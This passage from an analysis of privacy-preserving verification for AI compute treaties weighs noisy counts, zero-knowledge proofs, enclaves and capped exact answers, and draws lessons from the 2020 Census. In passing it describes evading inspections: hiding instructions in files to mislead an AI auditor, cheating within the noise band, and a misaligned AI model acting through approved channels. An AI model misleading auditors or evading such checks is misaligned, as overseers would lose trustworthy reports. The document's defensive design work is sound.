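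This does not reduce detection. If an alarm goes off at a noisy count of 4 or more, a compliant developer with no failures triggers it 1.3% of the time, and a one-unit violation triggers it 3.6% of the time. The second rate is e times the first, which is the largest ratio any method allows at ε = 1. For a compute total, the environment can round each workload to whole chip-hours before adding them up.

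A finite number of random bits can't reproduce these probabilities exactly, but the parties can round them in the direction that protects privacy. Sun and colleagues do this for their survey methods and show that the original ε still holds. Using whole numbers also helps the clusters get the same result, since a calculation with fractions can come out slightly differently on different processors.

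### Proving that a noisy count is correct

Zero-knowledge proofs could one day replace the sealed environment, and Cankaya treats them as a second option. The developer would then compute the noisy count on its own machines and prove that both the count and the noise were correct.

VerDP, an early system for such proofs, dates from 2015. It checks the work of analysts who query a private database but, as Bell and colleagues point out, requires trusting the data holder. An inspection can't rely on that trust because the data holder is the party under suspicion.

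Biswas and Cormode don't trust the data holder. Their noise is the number of heads in a long series of coin tosses, minus the average number. For each coin, the data holder commits to a secret bit and proves that it is 0 or 1, since a hidden value such as 50 would shift the count. The two sides then toss a public coin, and the secret bit flips only if the toss is 1. Suppose the secret bits are 1, 1, 0, 1 and the public tosses are 0, 1, 1, 0. The final coins are 1, 0, 1, 1, where 1 means heads. There are three heads and the average is two, so the noise is +1 and a true count of 3 becomes 4.

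The verifier helps to draw the noise and can check the result without seeing the noise or any of the secret bits. The protocol uses commitments that anyone can add together without opening them. The verifier applies the public flips to the closed commitments, adds them to the commitments for the data, and checks that the sum matches the published total.

This kind of noise makes violations harder to detect than Laplace noise does. By Bell and colleagues' formula, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶ require about 120 coins, which gives a standard deviation of 5.4. A violation must then reach about 25 units for the verifier to keep both error rates at 1%, compared with 7.8 units for Laplace noise. Bell and colleagues think their method could also produce discrete Laplace noise, but they leave that to future work.

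They call their central tool a random variable commitment. It convinces the verifier that a sealed number came from the agreed distribution, without revealing the number. The two sides can prepare many of these commitments before anyone asks a question, so each answer needs only a quick check. They also analyze what a failure message can reveal. For example, if equipment crashed only on jobs in an experimental number format, a failure message would reveal that the developer uses that format. If a malfunctioning or dishonest data holder causes a failure with probability 1%, δ can rise by as much as 2.7 percentage points at ε = 1.

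Biswas and Cormode prove that any such protocol must rely on a computationally hard problem to guarantee either the data holder's honesty or the secrecy of the data. The commitments used by Bell and colleagues make secrecy unconditional, so a verifier that keeps them for thirty years still can't open them. However, a developer that can solve the underlying problem during the inspection can cheat.

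### Proofs for private training

Other systems prove that a developer trained a model with differential privacy. *Confidential-DPproof* (Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues, 2024) produces a certificate for a complete training run without revealing the model or the data. Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues, in *VeriDP* (2026), object that a single certificate can't show which step went wrong. Their system proves for each step that the trainer used the declared data, limited the influence of each example and added the right Gaussian noise, then folds these proofs into one short proof. The seed for the noise must be unbiased, because a trainer could otherwise search for a seed that produces convenient noise.

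Repetto and colleagues prove that noise meets the requirements of PAC privacy, the definition based on an adversary's chance of reconstructing the data. The data holder computes how much noise it needs, publishes a hash of the settings, and proves that the noise follows from those settings and a secret seed. In the published algorithm, the data holder supplies the seed, so an inspection would need an extra step in which the verifier contributes to the seed. The design also assumes that the verifier follows the protocol, and a rival state might not.

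*Towards TEE-Certified DP* replaces most of the cryptography with an enclave, a protected part of a processor that outsiders can check remotely. The enclave draws the noise and keeps the random numbers secret, while ordinary GPUs do the heavy calculations. It recomputes some of the GPUs' work to catch cheating. Honest results can differ slightly between the two kinds of chip, so the enclave has to accept small differences, and small manipulations can go undetected within that tolerance. The paper therefore also limits the total difference allowed over the whole run.

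The reported costs come from very different tasks and machines.

| System | What it checks | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Biswas and Cormode | A noisy count of a million records | 5 to 7 seconds for each of the three slowest stages, with 262,144 coins |
| Bell and colleagues | A noisy count of 7,000 census records | 1.6 ms to answer and 0.038 ms to check, after a longer setup |
| Shamsabadi and colleagues | Training of a small image classifier | About 100 hours |
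| *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* | Training of a simple digit classifier | 3 hours on a laptop, compared with about 100 for the earlier method |
| Abdolmaleki and colleagues | Every step of a training run | 2–5 ms to verify a proof of 3–4 KB; the time to create it grows with the number of samples |
| *Towards TEE-Certified DP* | Training of language models | 4.4% to 14.9% more time than ordinary private training |

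### Adapting the proofs to an inspection

Most of these systems protect people whose records are in someone else's database or training set, so the main worry is that a company will add too little noise. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* cites a finding that one component of Apple's system ran with differential privacy switched off. A proof that the noise was large enough would satisfy the people in the data. An inspector also needs proof that the developer didn't manipulate the noise, so Bell and colleagues' two-sided guarantee is the better starting point.

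The proof would also have to start from the right data. A commitment stops a data holder from changing its database later, but it doesn't show that the database was accurate when it was committed. In an inspection, the hashes from the network devices could provide that assurance. But the counting protocols add commitments together, which doesn't work with ordinary hashes, so the developer would also have to prove that each committed pass or failure came from checking the record behind a particular hash.

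That further proof would take up nearly all the computing time. The time for the coin tosses is proportional to their number, so the 120 coins in the example would take a few milliseconds per stage at the speed that Biswas and Cormode measured. The zero-knowledge proofs of model outputs take many minutes of GPU time each, and an inspection needs hundreds of them. Enclaves would need far less computation, and a national regulator might accept them, but Cankaya considers it unlikely that rival states would trust each other's commercial chips.

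The counting protocols aren't enough for alarms that share one noisy threshold, as in the sparse vector technique. The developer would have to prove that a hidden count was below a hidden threshold, and use the same threshold every quarter for ten years. A sealed environment could do this without storing the threshold if each side kept its own random string and brought it back for every inspection. The original commitments would show that neither string had changed. The verifier's string would have to stay hidden from the developer throughout, because a developer that could calculate the threshold could keep its violations just small enough to avoid most alarms.

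## Exact answers under a cap as the alternative to noise

The parties can protect the developer without adding noise by letting the verifier ask only a few questions, each with a short list of permitted answers. The answers are exact, and the agreement limits the total number of bits the verifier receives. The parties also don't have to settle who generates the noise.

### Four answers and forty questions

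*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) proposes a protocol of this kind for private files such as source code. A language model running inside an enclave acts as the auditor. The verifier sends it questions, the auditor searches the developer's files, and a filter lets out only one of four words: true, false, unsure or error. The developer commits to a hash of every file at the start, so it can't swap files during the audit.

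A choice among four answers carries at most two bits, so a session of 40 questions reveals at most 80 bits. That is far too little to copy a model, and not enough to reveal a full 256-bit cryptographic key. But a verifier could ask for the key one bit at a time ("Is the first bit of the secret key 1?") and have all of it after seven sessions. The cap therefore has to cover the whole agreement, as a privacy budget does.

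Rowstron tested the protocol on the public code of 21 published computer science papers, treating the code as private. A second language model acted as the verifier and tried to answer five broad questions about each codebase. Two of the questions were whether the code implements the paper's system and whether it produced the paper's results. The answers to these two were yes in 37 of 42 cases, and the other five also seemed correct on inspection. When the verifier received a randomly chosen wrong paper instead, all 42 answers were no.

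The answers to the other three questions, on testing, code quality and cryptography, were less stable. Of these 63 answers, 18 changed between the two runs, although the code was the same. The answers are therefore exact only in the sense that nobody adds noise on purpose. An auditor's mistakes make detection less reliable without giving the developer provable privacy. Rowstron also gave a coding tool full access to the files. It disagreed with 11 of the 105 original answers, all on these three questions, but it wasn't an independent check because it also had the protocol's verdicts.

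The audits of the correct papers took 20 to 85 minutes and used 38 questions on average. Seven of the 21 audits used more than 40 questions, so a cap of 40 per audit would have cut those seven short.

The test leaves out the hardest parts of an inspection between rivals. Rowstron emulated the enclave and sent file contents to a commercial model over the internet, so the 80-bit limit applied to the verifier but not to the model's provider. The 21 codebases also weren't written to fool the auditor, whereas a dishonest developer could hide instructions in a file that make the model give a false answer. The protocol can't prevent this, but it keeps a signed record of everything the auditor read. Only the developer can decrypt the full record, which may be acceptable where a court can order decryption, but not between rival states.

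### Leaks through faults

Cankaya applies the same principle to the sealed environment, which releases as little as possible in a format agreed beforehand. The amount of information released depends on the format. A pass or alarm is one bit, naming one suspicious record among 300 takes about eight bits, and a list of any number of those records can carry 300 bits.

Faults can leak further information. Cankaya's figure of one bit per deliberate fault is too low if the faults in the verifier's device can be deliberately timed. If an agreement tolerates three faults in 40 quarterly inspections, there are 10,701 ways to place up to three faults, so their timing can carry 13.4 bits. A single tolerated fault in 1,000 checks can carry almost 10 bits. Even that could be serious by Cankaya's standard, and the draft doesn't set an acceptable total. A budget in bits, unlike one in ε, can include these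 leaks, as long as it counts the possible patterns of faults and not just the number of faults.

### Bits and epsilon

*Differential Privacy* (Alvim, Andrés and colleagues, 2011) measures a leak by how much an answer improves the chance of guessing a secret in one try. A one-bit leak doubles that chance, and a two-bit leak quadruples it. The table applies this measure to four ways of reporting on 300 pass/fail records. The noisy methods use ε = 1.

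| Answer | Most it reveals about all 300 records | Most it reveals about one record's result | ε for one record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact count | 8.2 bits | 1 bit | No finite value |
| Exact verdict | 1 bit | 1 bit | No finite value |
| Noisy count | 7.1 bits | 0.55 bits | 1 |
| Randomised verdict | 0.55 bits | 0.55 bits | 1 |

An exact verdict reveals little in total, but all of that information can be about the defence ministry's record. If the alarm goes off at three failures and the verifier knows that exactly two other records failed, the verdict shows with certainty whether the ministry's record failed too. The noisy count reveals much more about the records as a group, because it shows roughly how many failed. But it reveals at most 0.55 bits about the ministry's record, even to a verifier that knows the other 299 results.

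The randomised verdict in the last row uses randomised response, a technique from surveys on sensitive subjects. The environment reports the true verdict with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 73% at ε = 1, and the opposite verdict otherwise. *Information-Theoretic Approaches to Differential Privacy* (2022) gives the limit on what a one-bit answer can leak as log₂(2e^ε/(1 + e^ε)), which is 0.55 bits at ε = 1. The verdict satisfies both a cap in bits and a limit on ε, but at ε = 1, 27% of compliant developers would set off the alarm. Error rates of 1% require an ε of at least ln 99, as shown earlier.

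Neither kind of guarantee implies the other. Alvim and colleagues point out that an answer can leak almost nothing on average and still have no finite ε, if it occurs very rarely in one state of the evidence and never in a neighbouring one. Conversely, differential privacy doesn't limit the length of an output. A list of separately randomised results for all 300 records would still have an ε of 1 for each record, but the whole list could leak 164 bits.

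Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, call the two approaches incomparable but put both on a common scale. The paper studies analysts who reuse the same test data until their results look better than they are. Its scale, max-information, measures the most an output can change the probability of any particular dataset. Max-information adds up across short exact answers and noisy ones, so an agreement could use both and track a single total in bits. That total covers the evidence as a whole, though, and is not a separate guarantee about the ministry's record.

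### Finding a secret number

Suppose the secret is the size of the developer's largest training run, and the verifier knows only that it is a whole number from 1 to 1,024, in thousands of chip-hours. The verifier asks whether the number is above 512, then, depending on the answer, whether it is above 256 or 768, and so on. Each exact answer halves the range, so the verifier can identify the number with ten answers, or four such numbers with forty.

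If a secret number has 1,024 possible values, a cap of three yes/no questions that each halve the range leaves 128 possibilities. But if the verifier already suspects that the number is 700, it can confirm this with only two questions, whether the number is above 699 and whether it is above 700. A cap therefore protects long secrets such as model weights well, but it gives little protection to short secrets that the verifier can almost guess.

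Now let the environment randomise each answer, with ε covering any change in the number:

- At ε = 1 per answer, all ten answers are correct 4.4% of the time. The total ε is 10.
- At ε = 0.1 per answer, they are all correct 0.16% of the time. The total ε is 1.
- A blind guess is right 0.1% of the time.

Randomising answers no longer protects the number if the verifier can repeat questions and the environment randomises each answer independently. At ε = 1, asking each of the ten questions 41 times and taking the majority answer finds the number with 99% probability. That takes 410 answers and a total ε of 410, so randomised answers need a cap too.

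It is better to add noise to the number once and answer every question from the same noisy number. The total privacy loss then stays fixed however many questions follow, because each answer is computed only from that number. With Laplace noise of scale 50, the verifier can find the noisy number exactly, but it knows the true number only to within 150, with 95% confidence.

### Many rules or small violations

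A cap limits how many answers the verifier gets. With 40 yes-or-no questions, it can check 40 rules but not a 41st, and each check can detect even a single violating record in the sample.

With noise, the verifier can check any number of rules, but each check becomes less sensitive as rules are added. Suppose one workload can affect every count, and the total ε is 1. With Laplace noise and error rates of 1%, the smallest violation the verifier can detect is 7.8 units if it checks one rule, 39 if it checks five, and 313 if it checks 40. The last figure is larger than the total number of workloads in the inspection.

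The verifier can cover more rules under the same cap in two ways. If the agreement has 200 rules, the verifier can secretly pick 40 at random to check. A violation of any one rule then has a 20% chance of being inspected, which may be enough to deter a cautious developer. The verifier can also ask a single question about whether any record broke any of the 200 rules. A no settles all of them with one bit, and after a yes, eight more yes-or-no questions can identify a single broken rule. However, a false alarm on any of the 200 checks would produce a false yes to the combined question. That question may also be too complicated for an AI auditor, since Rowstron's verifier split each broad question into seven or eight narrow ones on average.

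Exact answers also remove the need to calculate a sensitivity. One of Dwork and colleagues' methods can therefore accept any yes-or-no question about the data. In the earlier example, clipping concealed a forbidden run of 2 million chip-hours. Asking whether any workload exceeded a million chip-hours would easily catch it. The advantage is even clearer for questions about code, because whether a program contains a way to switch off monitoring can depend on one line in one file, and noise strong enough to hide any single file would also hide the answer.

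### What a zero-knowledge proof leaves visible

Zero-knowledge proofs solve a different problem, so they don't make either method unnecessary. According to Cankaya, such a proof shows that the developer knows private data w for which a public computation C, given public input x, produces public output y. The verifier learns nothing about w beyond what x and y already imply.

If y is the number of failures, the proof hides the 300 records but reveals the count. A proof that three records failed, followed by a proof that two failed when the ministry's record is left out, reveals that the ministry's record failed, just as two answers from the sealed environment would. The parties therefore still have to choose whether y is a single verdict under a cap or a noisy count with a proof that the noise was generated honestly, as in the protocols described earlier.

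The computation C can also reveal sensitive information. Cankaya notes that standard systems for proving the outputs of AI models hide the weights but require the architecture to be public, including details such as the number of layers. Many developers would want to keep the architecture secret. A newer method hides it and reveals only the model's approximate size, but the method is designed for convolutional networks, which are used mainly for images.

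### Noise only near the threshold

Exact answers under a cap are better when even a single banned workload matters and the main secrets are large, like weights or source code. Noise is better when the verifier may already know almost everything except one small fact, and the violations that matter are much larger than that fact.

A hybrid scheme would allow few questions, fix the thresholds beforehand, and randomise the verdict only when the count is close to a threshold. Large violations would always trigger the alarm, and a clean sample never would. The environment would also have to hide whether it had randomised a verdict, because revealing a randomised verdict would show that the count was close to a threshold.

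With δ = 0, the hybrid has no formal privacy guarantee. As the count rises, the probability of an alarm must change from zero to a positive value at some count. An alarm at that count rules out the count one below it, and no finite ε allows that.

A positive δ can cover this step if the step is small enough. Suppose the environment adds Laplace noise of scale 1 only when the count is within 5 of the threshold. The alarm then goes off 0.34% of the time when the count is five below the threshold, and never when it is six below. So δ has to be at least 0.34%, which is over 3,000 times the usual one in a million.

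Geng, Ding and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy and Utility Tradeoff in Approximate Differential Privacy*, show how to do it properly. Their noise follows the Laplace curve up to a fixed size and never exceeds it. For sensitivity Δ, the largest possible noise is

(Δ/ε) × ln(1 + (e^ε − 1)/(2δ))

which is 13.7 for a failure count at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. Verdicts on counts further than that from the threshold are always exact, and the (ε, δ) guarantee holds for every count. So the hybrid can keep a formal guarantee, but the zone of random verdicts is about 27 units wide.

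A cleverer rule can't make the zone narrower. In *Optimal partition selection with Rényi differential privacy*, Harrison and Manurangsi (2026) study when to publish an item, such as a search term, that must never appear if nobody used it. The best rule raises the probability of publication as much as the privacy guarantee allows with each additional user. With the same ε and δ, this rule gives the following for an alarm that must never go off at zero failures.

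| Failed records | Probability of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 1.3% |
| 12 | 9.5% |
| 14 | 70% |
| 16 | 96% |
| 18 | 99.5% |
| 28 | 100% |

A developer with no failures never causes a false alarm, but a violation has to reach 18 units before the verifier detects it 99% of the time. With ordinary Laplace noise and a 1% false alarm rate, a violation of 7.8 units is enough for the same detection rate.

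The zone also widens quickly with the number of questions. If five questions share a total ε of 1 and a total δ of 10⁻⁶, the verdict is random within 66 units of each threshold. With 40 questions the distance is 525 units, so no verdict on 300 workloads would be certain to be exact. The hybrid is therefore practical only with very few questions.

The parties can also choose which of them the noise disadvantages. Case, Honaker and Movahedi (2021), in *The Privacy-preserving Padding Problem*, design noise that is never negative. In their example, a host must tell the butler how many dinner guests to expect without revealing whether a particular guest is coming, and the number must never be too low. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, this noise adds 13.7 on average and at most 27.3.

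If an inspection used it, the released figure would never be lower than the true one. Even a one-unit violation would always set off the alarm, but so would almost any compliant developer just under the limit. To be sure of avoiding false alarms, a developer would have to stay about 28 units below the limit. It could plan for that margin under a compute limit, but not under a limit of zero banned workloads, because it can't run fewer than zero.

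## What a noisy alarm justifies

Suppose a treaty covers 100 data centres, and one of them is breaking the rules. Each quarter, the verifier carries out a noisy inspection at every site, with a 1% false alarm rate and a 60% chance of detecting the violation. A round of inspections then produces an average of 0.6 alarms at the violating site and 0.99 at the other 99 sites together. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an alarm is real is

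0.6 / (0.6 + 0.99) = 38%

An alarm is 60 times as likely at the violating site as at any one compliant site, but there are 99 compliant sites, so about five in eight alarms are false. A pass lowers the chance that a site is in violation from 1% to 0.4%.

The chance that an alarm is real depends heavily on the base rate, the share of sites in violation before the inspection. An alarm is real 87% of the time if 10 of 100 sites are in violation, but only 6% of the time if 1 of 1,000 is. Nobody knows the true share, and rival states will estimate it differently, so one side may treat an alarm as near-proof while the other dismisses it as noise. An agreement that deters cheating also lowers the base rate, so a larger share of its alarms will be false.

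### How epsilon changes the meaning of an alarm

With Laplace noise at ε = 1 and a 1% false alarm rate, the verifier has a 60% chance of detecting a violation of slightly more than four units, ignoring sampling variation. The table shows results for the same violation at other values of ε. With a larger ε, the verifier can detect more violations at the same false alarm rate, or raise the threshold to get fewer false alarms at the same detection probability.

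| ε | Detection with 1% false alarms | Chance that such an alarm is real | False alarms with 60% detection | Chance that such an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 41% | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 7.9% | 7.4% | 7.9% | 7.1% |
| 1 | 60% | 38% | 1% | 38% |
| 2 | 99.4% | 50% | 0.016% | 97% |
| 3 | 99.99% | 50% | 0.0003% | 99.96% |

If the false alarm rate stays at 1%, even perfect detection can't raise the chance that an alarm is real above about 50%, because the compliant sites still produce about one false alarm per round. A verifier that wants believable alarms should use the larger ε to raise the threshold and reduce false alarms.

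Even a high reading is limited evidence of this particular violation. At ε = 1, no released number can multiply the odds of the violation by more than about 62, so even a count of 8 leaves its probability at 39% or less. A high count would be stronger evidence of a larger violation, if the verifier thinks one is plausible. For a one-unit violation, an alarm at ε = 1 can raise the probability from 1% to at most 2.7%.

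### When modest detection deters

An inspection can deter violations that it would often miss. As stated earlier, deterrence requires the detection probability times the penalty to exceed the gain. Cankaya takes this rule from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, who studied covert adversaries, meaning parties that are willing to cheat but don't want to be caught. Protocols for such adversaries let some cheating succeed and guarantee only a minimum chance of detecting each attempt.

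Suppose a forbidden training run is worth $1 billion to a developer, and the penalty is a loss of chip imports that costs it $5 billion. The developer breaks even if the chance of detection is 20%, or 21% if false alarms bring the same penalty. With Laplace noise at ε = 1, a verifier has a 21% chance of detecting a violation of three units, but the violation must be 7.8 units for that chance to reach 99%. A verifier that only needs to deter this developer can therefore accept about 2.6 times as much noise as one that needs to catch it almost every time.

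This works only if alarms lead to the penalty often enough. If half of them do, the break-even detection probability is 41%. If only one in five does, even certain detection won't deter the developer. The inspection with 60% detection deters this developer only if at least 34% of alarms lead to the penalty. But a verifier that knows most alarms are false will hesitate to punish anyone, and the developer can predict this. Deterrence therefore depends on a way to sort real alarms from false ones.

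It also helps if the verifier can convince others. *Calling Out Cheaters* points out that in the basic covert model, a party that catches a cheater can't prove it to a judge. The paper adds a certificate that the honest party can publish without revealing its input and that a dishonest party can't forge to frame an innocent one. It suggests that fear of public humiliation or legal consequences would make even a small chance of detection enough to deter cheating, though this is a belief about behaviour, not an experimental result. A noisy count can't serve as such a certificate, because a compliant developer could have produced any value, but an exact mismatch between a record and its hash comes much closer.

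If a covert run would give a state a decisive military advantage, the gain may outweigh any realistic penalty. Cankaya also notes that the consequences have to come in time. According to one reply to the draft, deterrence may also fail against a misaligned AI model working through approved channels, because what happens after it is caught may not affect its choices.

### Hiding among the false alarms

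Another reply to Cankaya's overview argues that a violator doesn't need to evade the samples, because it can "sit inside the noise band" while the verifier learns from false alarms to ignore anomalies. A third reply predicts that AI agents screening records for banned uses will flag so many harmless ones that a cheating developer could persuade the verifier to disregard the flags.

These objections concern mistakes by the screening software, but deliberately added privacy noise creates the same opportunity. The noise has one advantage over software errors because both sides know its distribution exactly and each draw is independent. The verifier can therefore calculate how many false alarms to expect and notice when there are too many.

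Suppose a violator limits itself to two failed records per quarter, the noise has ε = 1, and no workload lasts longer than a quarter. The alarm then goes off in 7.4% of quarters, compared with 1% for a compliant developer. Over ten years, the violator sets off about three alarms on average and the compliant developer 0.4. If the verifier investigates every developer with at least three alarms in a decade, it will investigate 58% of such violators and 0.75% of compliant developers.

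Adding up the released counts works much better, because readings below the threshold are evidence too. After about eleven quarters, the verifier can use the total to tell this violator from a compliant developer, with error rates of 1%. The sequential tests described earlier can do this continuously. The verifier has to add up the raw numbers, including the negative ones. If it replaced negative readings with zero, a compliant developer with no failures would appear to average 0.5 failures per quarter, or 20 over ten years.

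Accumulated evidence doesn't fully resolve the objection. A violator averaging half a failure per quarter could continue for about 43 years before the total was equally conclusive. A small violation that lasts only one quarter produces no further evidence to accumulate. If the developer's secrets last for years, the noise must be large enough to hide small lasting differences, including small lasting violations.

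Screening errors are harder to deal with because their rate is uncertain and the developer can influence it. Suppose the software wrongly flags 1% of harmless records, or three in a sample of 300. A violator whose banned workloads add three more flags would have six, but a compliant developer could also have six if it runs twice as many harmless workloads that resemble banned ones. Repeating the inspection with the same software would never distinguish the two developers.

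According to the "noise band" reply, the false alarm rate limits what any follow-up procedure can establish, whoever runs it. This is true if the procedure keeps using the same detector, but probably too pessimistic if inspectors can eventually examine the disputed records directly.

### From a noisy screen to exact records

Cankaya proposes testing the system before deployment to learn which false alarms are typical, and agreeing beforehand on increasing levels of disclosure that end in a finding of technical error or malice. The draft leaves the details open. With the numbers used so far, one version would have three stages:

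1. **Noisy screen.** Each quarter, the sealed environment checks 300 records and releases the number of failures at ε = 1. A reading above 3.9 is an alarm, and the chance that it is real is 38%.
2. **Fresh sample.** After an alarm, the environment checks 1,000 other records from the same quarter and releases the count at ε = 3. A compliant developer exceeds a threshold of 2.1 once in a thousand times. If this alarm goes off too, the chance of a violation is 99.8%.
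3. **Exact disclosure.** The environment identifies the records that failed, and the developer shows them to inspectors from both sides.

The fresh sample is reliable because it is larger and less noisy. If four records in 300 break the rules, a sample of 1,000 contains about 13 of them on average, and the verifier misses the violation about once in 8,000 times, so a pass at this stage practically clears the site. The developer can't alter its records after the first alarm because the verifier already holds the hashes for that quarter.

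These figures assume that compliant records never fail. If one in a thousand fails for technical reasons, the second threshold has to rise to about 5.5 to keep false alarms below 0.1%. At that threshold, the fresh sample still catches 99.5% of such violations.

Exact disclosure gives the disputed records no differential privacy, so the developer has to accept this possibility when it signs the agreement. The agreement also has to treat a refusal as a confirmed violation, or a guilty developer would refuse. A compliant developer whose records never fail reaches the third stage in one inspection in 100,000. With 100 sites inspected quarterly, there is a 4% chance that this happens at least once in ten years. In that case, the environment would report no failed records, and the developer would have none to show.

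Inspecting the records can prove that a banned model ran, but not always why. An engineer may have loaded the wrong file, or a manager may have ordered the run and prepared that excuse. A state could exploit this ambiguity by making each violation look like a different accident. Cankaya says that what an investigation should involve is partly a political question and leaves it outside the draft. The replies don't settle it either.

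### What false alarms cost a compliant developer

Every false alarm at the first stage leads to a second, less noisy answer. If a workload can have one record in each sample, its total ε rises from 1 to 4. An observer who starts at even odds on whether the workload's records failed can then become 98% sure rather than 73% sure.

A false alarm happens in only 1% of quarters, so the average ε is 1.03. But the developer can't know beforehand which quarters will have one, so it can only rely on a guarantee of ε = 4. Taking the fresh sample only from workloads that weren't in the first sample lowers this to 3, but the observer can still become 95% sure.

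If secrets must be protected for ten years, the privacy budget for that period must also cover follow-up questions. In the earlier Gaussian-noise plan, with a total μ of 1, a follow-up with μ = 0.5 uses a quarter of the ten-year budget. At a 1% false alarm rate, a compliant developer can expect 0.4 false alarms over the decade, so follow-ups use a tenth of the budget on average.

Planning for the average would be risky, because the developer has a 6% chance of two or more false alarms. To be 99% sure that the budget lasts ten years, the parties would have to reserve half of it for two follow-ups. Routine inspections would then need more noise, which would raise the smallest one-quarter violation they can reliably detect from 29 units to 42. Lowering the false alarm rate to 0.1% would halve the reserve, but it would also require a higher threshold, so the smallest detectable violation would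 fall only to about 40 units.

False alarms also take up inspectors' time. Across 99 compliant sites, they would cause about 40 second-stage checks in ten years.

### The 2020 Census as a test

The closest real test of how noise affects rule enforcement comes from the 2020 US Census. The Census Bureau used a differentially private system called TopDown, which added noise to the population counts of every area smaller than a state. It then adjusted the results so that no count was negative and the counts for smaller areas added up to those for the larger areas containing them.

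States use these counts to draw electoral districts with roughly equal populations. For state legislatures, courts normally accept a difference of up to 10% between the largest and smallest districts. They require congressional districts to have nearly equal populations. A map that meets a limit under the published counts may exceed it under the confidential ones.

Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues tested this in *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting* (2021), using 2010 data that the Bureau had processed with the new system. They used software to draw thousands of maps from the noisy data, then measured the districts with the counts originally published in 2010. Of 10,000 Pennsylvania congressional maps drawn to a 0.1% limit at ε = 12.2, 9,915 exceeded the limit on the original counts.

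They also examined a voting rights case about the school board in East Ramapo, New York, where the number of districts with a Black and Hispanic majority mattered. The race of individual voters wasn't on record, so the researchers estimated it from names, addresses and census data. Of the 6,774 maps that had two such districts in the original data, 58% had fewer than two in the noisy data. The noisy data never showed too many. Kenny and colleagues concluded that the noise made it impossible to comply accurately with the equal-population rule as courts then interpreted it.

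The Bureau raised ε to 19.61 for the final system, partly in response to an earlier version of the paper. In the congressional districts that the team checked, the largest error fell from 2,164 people to 319. But maps drawn to strict limits still often failed to meet them, and the undercount in East Ramapo remained. Kenny and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the adjustments the Bureau made after adding noise, which tended to lower the counts in racially mixed precincts and raise them in more uniform ones. A larger privacy budget probably wouldn't correct that bias.

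Cohen, Duchin and colleagues (2022), in *Census TopDown*, reached a much more reassuring conclusion. They ran an early version of TopDown on individual records for Texas that collaborators had reconstructed from published 2010 tables, repeating the run 16 times for each of 20 ways of setting and dividing the privacy budget. For districts of about 13,000 people, allocating ε = 1 to the levels below the national one produced errors in the low hundreds.

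They also tested whether analysts could still detect racially polarised voting, which plaintiffs must show to win a voting rights case. For a 2018 primary runoff in Dallas County, they used a standard regression across all 827 precincts to estimate Hispanic support for one candidate. The estimates had a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points across noise runs, mainly because of 201 precincts with fewer than ten votes each. Without those precincts, the standard deviation fell to 0.2 points, and the average estimate was 84.8% with or without noise.

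The two teams mostly asked different questions. Kenny and colleagues applied strict limits to noisy data without correcting for the noise, while Cohen and colleagues measured the size of the errors and made the analysis more robust. Cianfarani and Cohen (2024) suggest in *Understanding and Mitigating the Impacts of Differentially Private Census Data* that the earlier Texas study's lack of attention to sharp thresholds may help explain the disagreement. Aloni Cohen also worked on the Texas study, so this isn't an entirely independent judgement.

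Cianfarani and Cohen used noisy data from the final system to generate 100,000 maps for each of 93 state legislative chambers, with a 5% limit. In half of the chambers, at least 40% of the maps exceeded 5% on the original counts, which confirms that small errors can cause frequent violations of a threshold. A small safety margin removed most of these violations. When the limit was lowered to 4.5%, over half of the chambers had no maps above 5% on the original counts. At 4%, 90% of the chambers had none.

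The margin works because the errors were small compared with the 5% limit. In the Louisiana state senate, their standard deviation was 0.08% of a district's population, so only districts already close to the limit could cross it. Nothing in the software kept districts away from the limit, and a map fails if even one of its districts crosses it.

Deliberately aiming for a threshold makes errors more common. The noise changed the count of majority-Black districts in 9% of ordinary maps of the Georgia state house. When the software tried to create as many such districts as possible, the figure rose to 66%, because many of the districts had only a slight majority. The noisy data usually showed too many, the opposite of the result in East Ramapo. Cianfarani and Cohen attribute the difference mainly to how the two studies counted majorities and generated maps. An AI developer that plans to use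 exactly as much computing as the law allows would face a similar risk of false alarms.

The studies have limits even as evidence about the Census. They used maps drawn by software, which differ from the ones people would draw. The original 2010 counts by race weren't exact either, because the Bureau had swapped some households' data between areas to protect privacy. *Evaluating the Impacts of Swapping on the US Decennial Census* (2025) finds that swapping and TopDown can cause errors of similar size but bias the results in different directions. The swapping didn't change population totals, so the findings on district size are more reliable than those on race.

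The Bureau later released the unadjusted noisy counts. *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection* (2023) used them to compare the errors from noise, adjustments and swapping. AI inspectors should likewise keep their raw noisy counts, so that both sides can distinguish the effects of privacy noise from those of later processing.

An AI inspection also differs from redistricting because the developer knows its exact figures. A mapmaker sees only the noisy counts and can leave a margin to avoid breaking the rule by accident, but a dishonest developer won't leave one voluntarily. The verifier could impose a margin by lowering the permitted limit, but that would also restrict honest developers. Redistricting also has no equivalent of the follow-up stages, since courts generally treat the published counts as correct and don't check them against the confidential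 records. The Census value of ε = 19.61 can't serve as a guide for inspections either, because it covers a large set of population tables and a different unit of protection.

Wang (2026), in *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, reports that a new order bans the Census Bureau from using noise to protect privacy, and that the bureau may have to publish less data for redistricting as a result. Officials conceded in August 2026 that the ban would make some data impossible to publish, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*. A verifier under an inspection agreement could likewise lose information if a later government rejects the noise, unless the parties have already agreed on which exact answers the verifier would receive instead.
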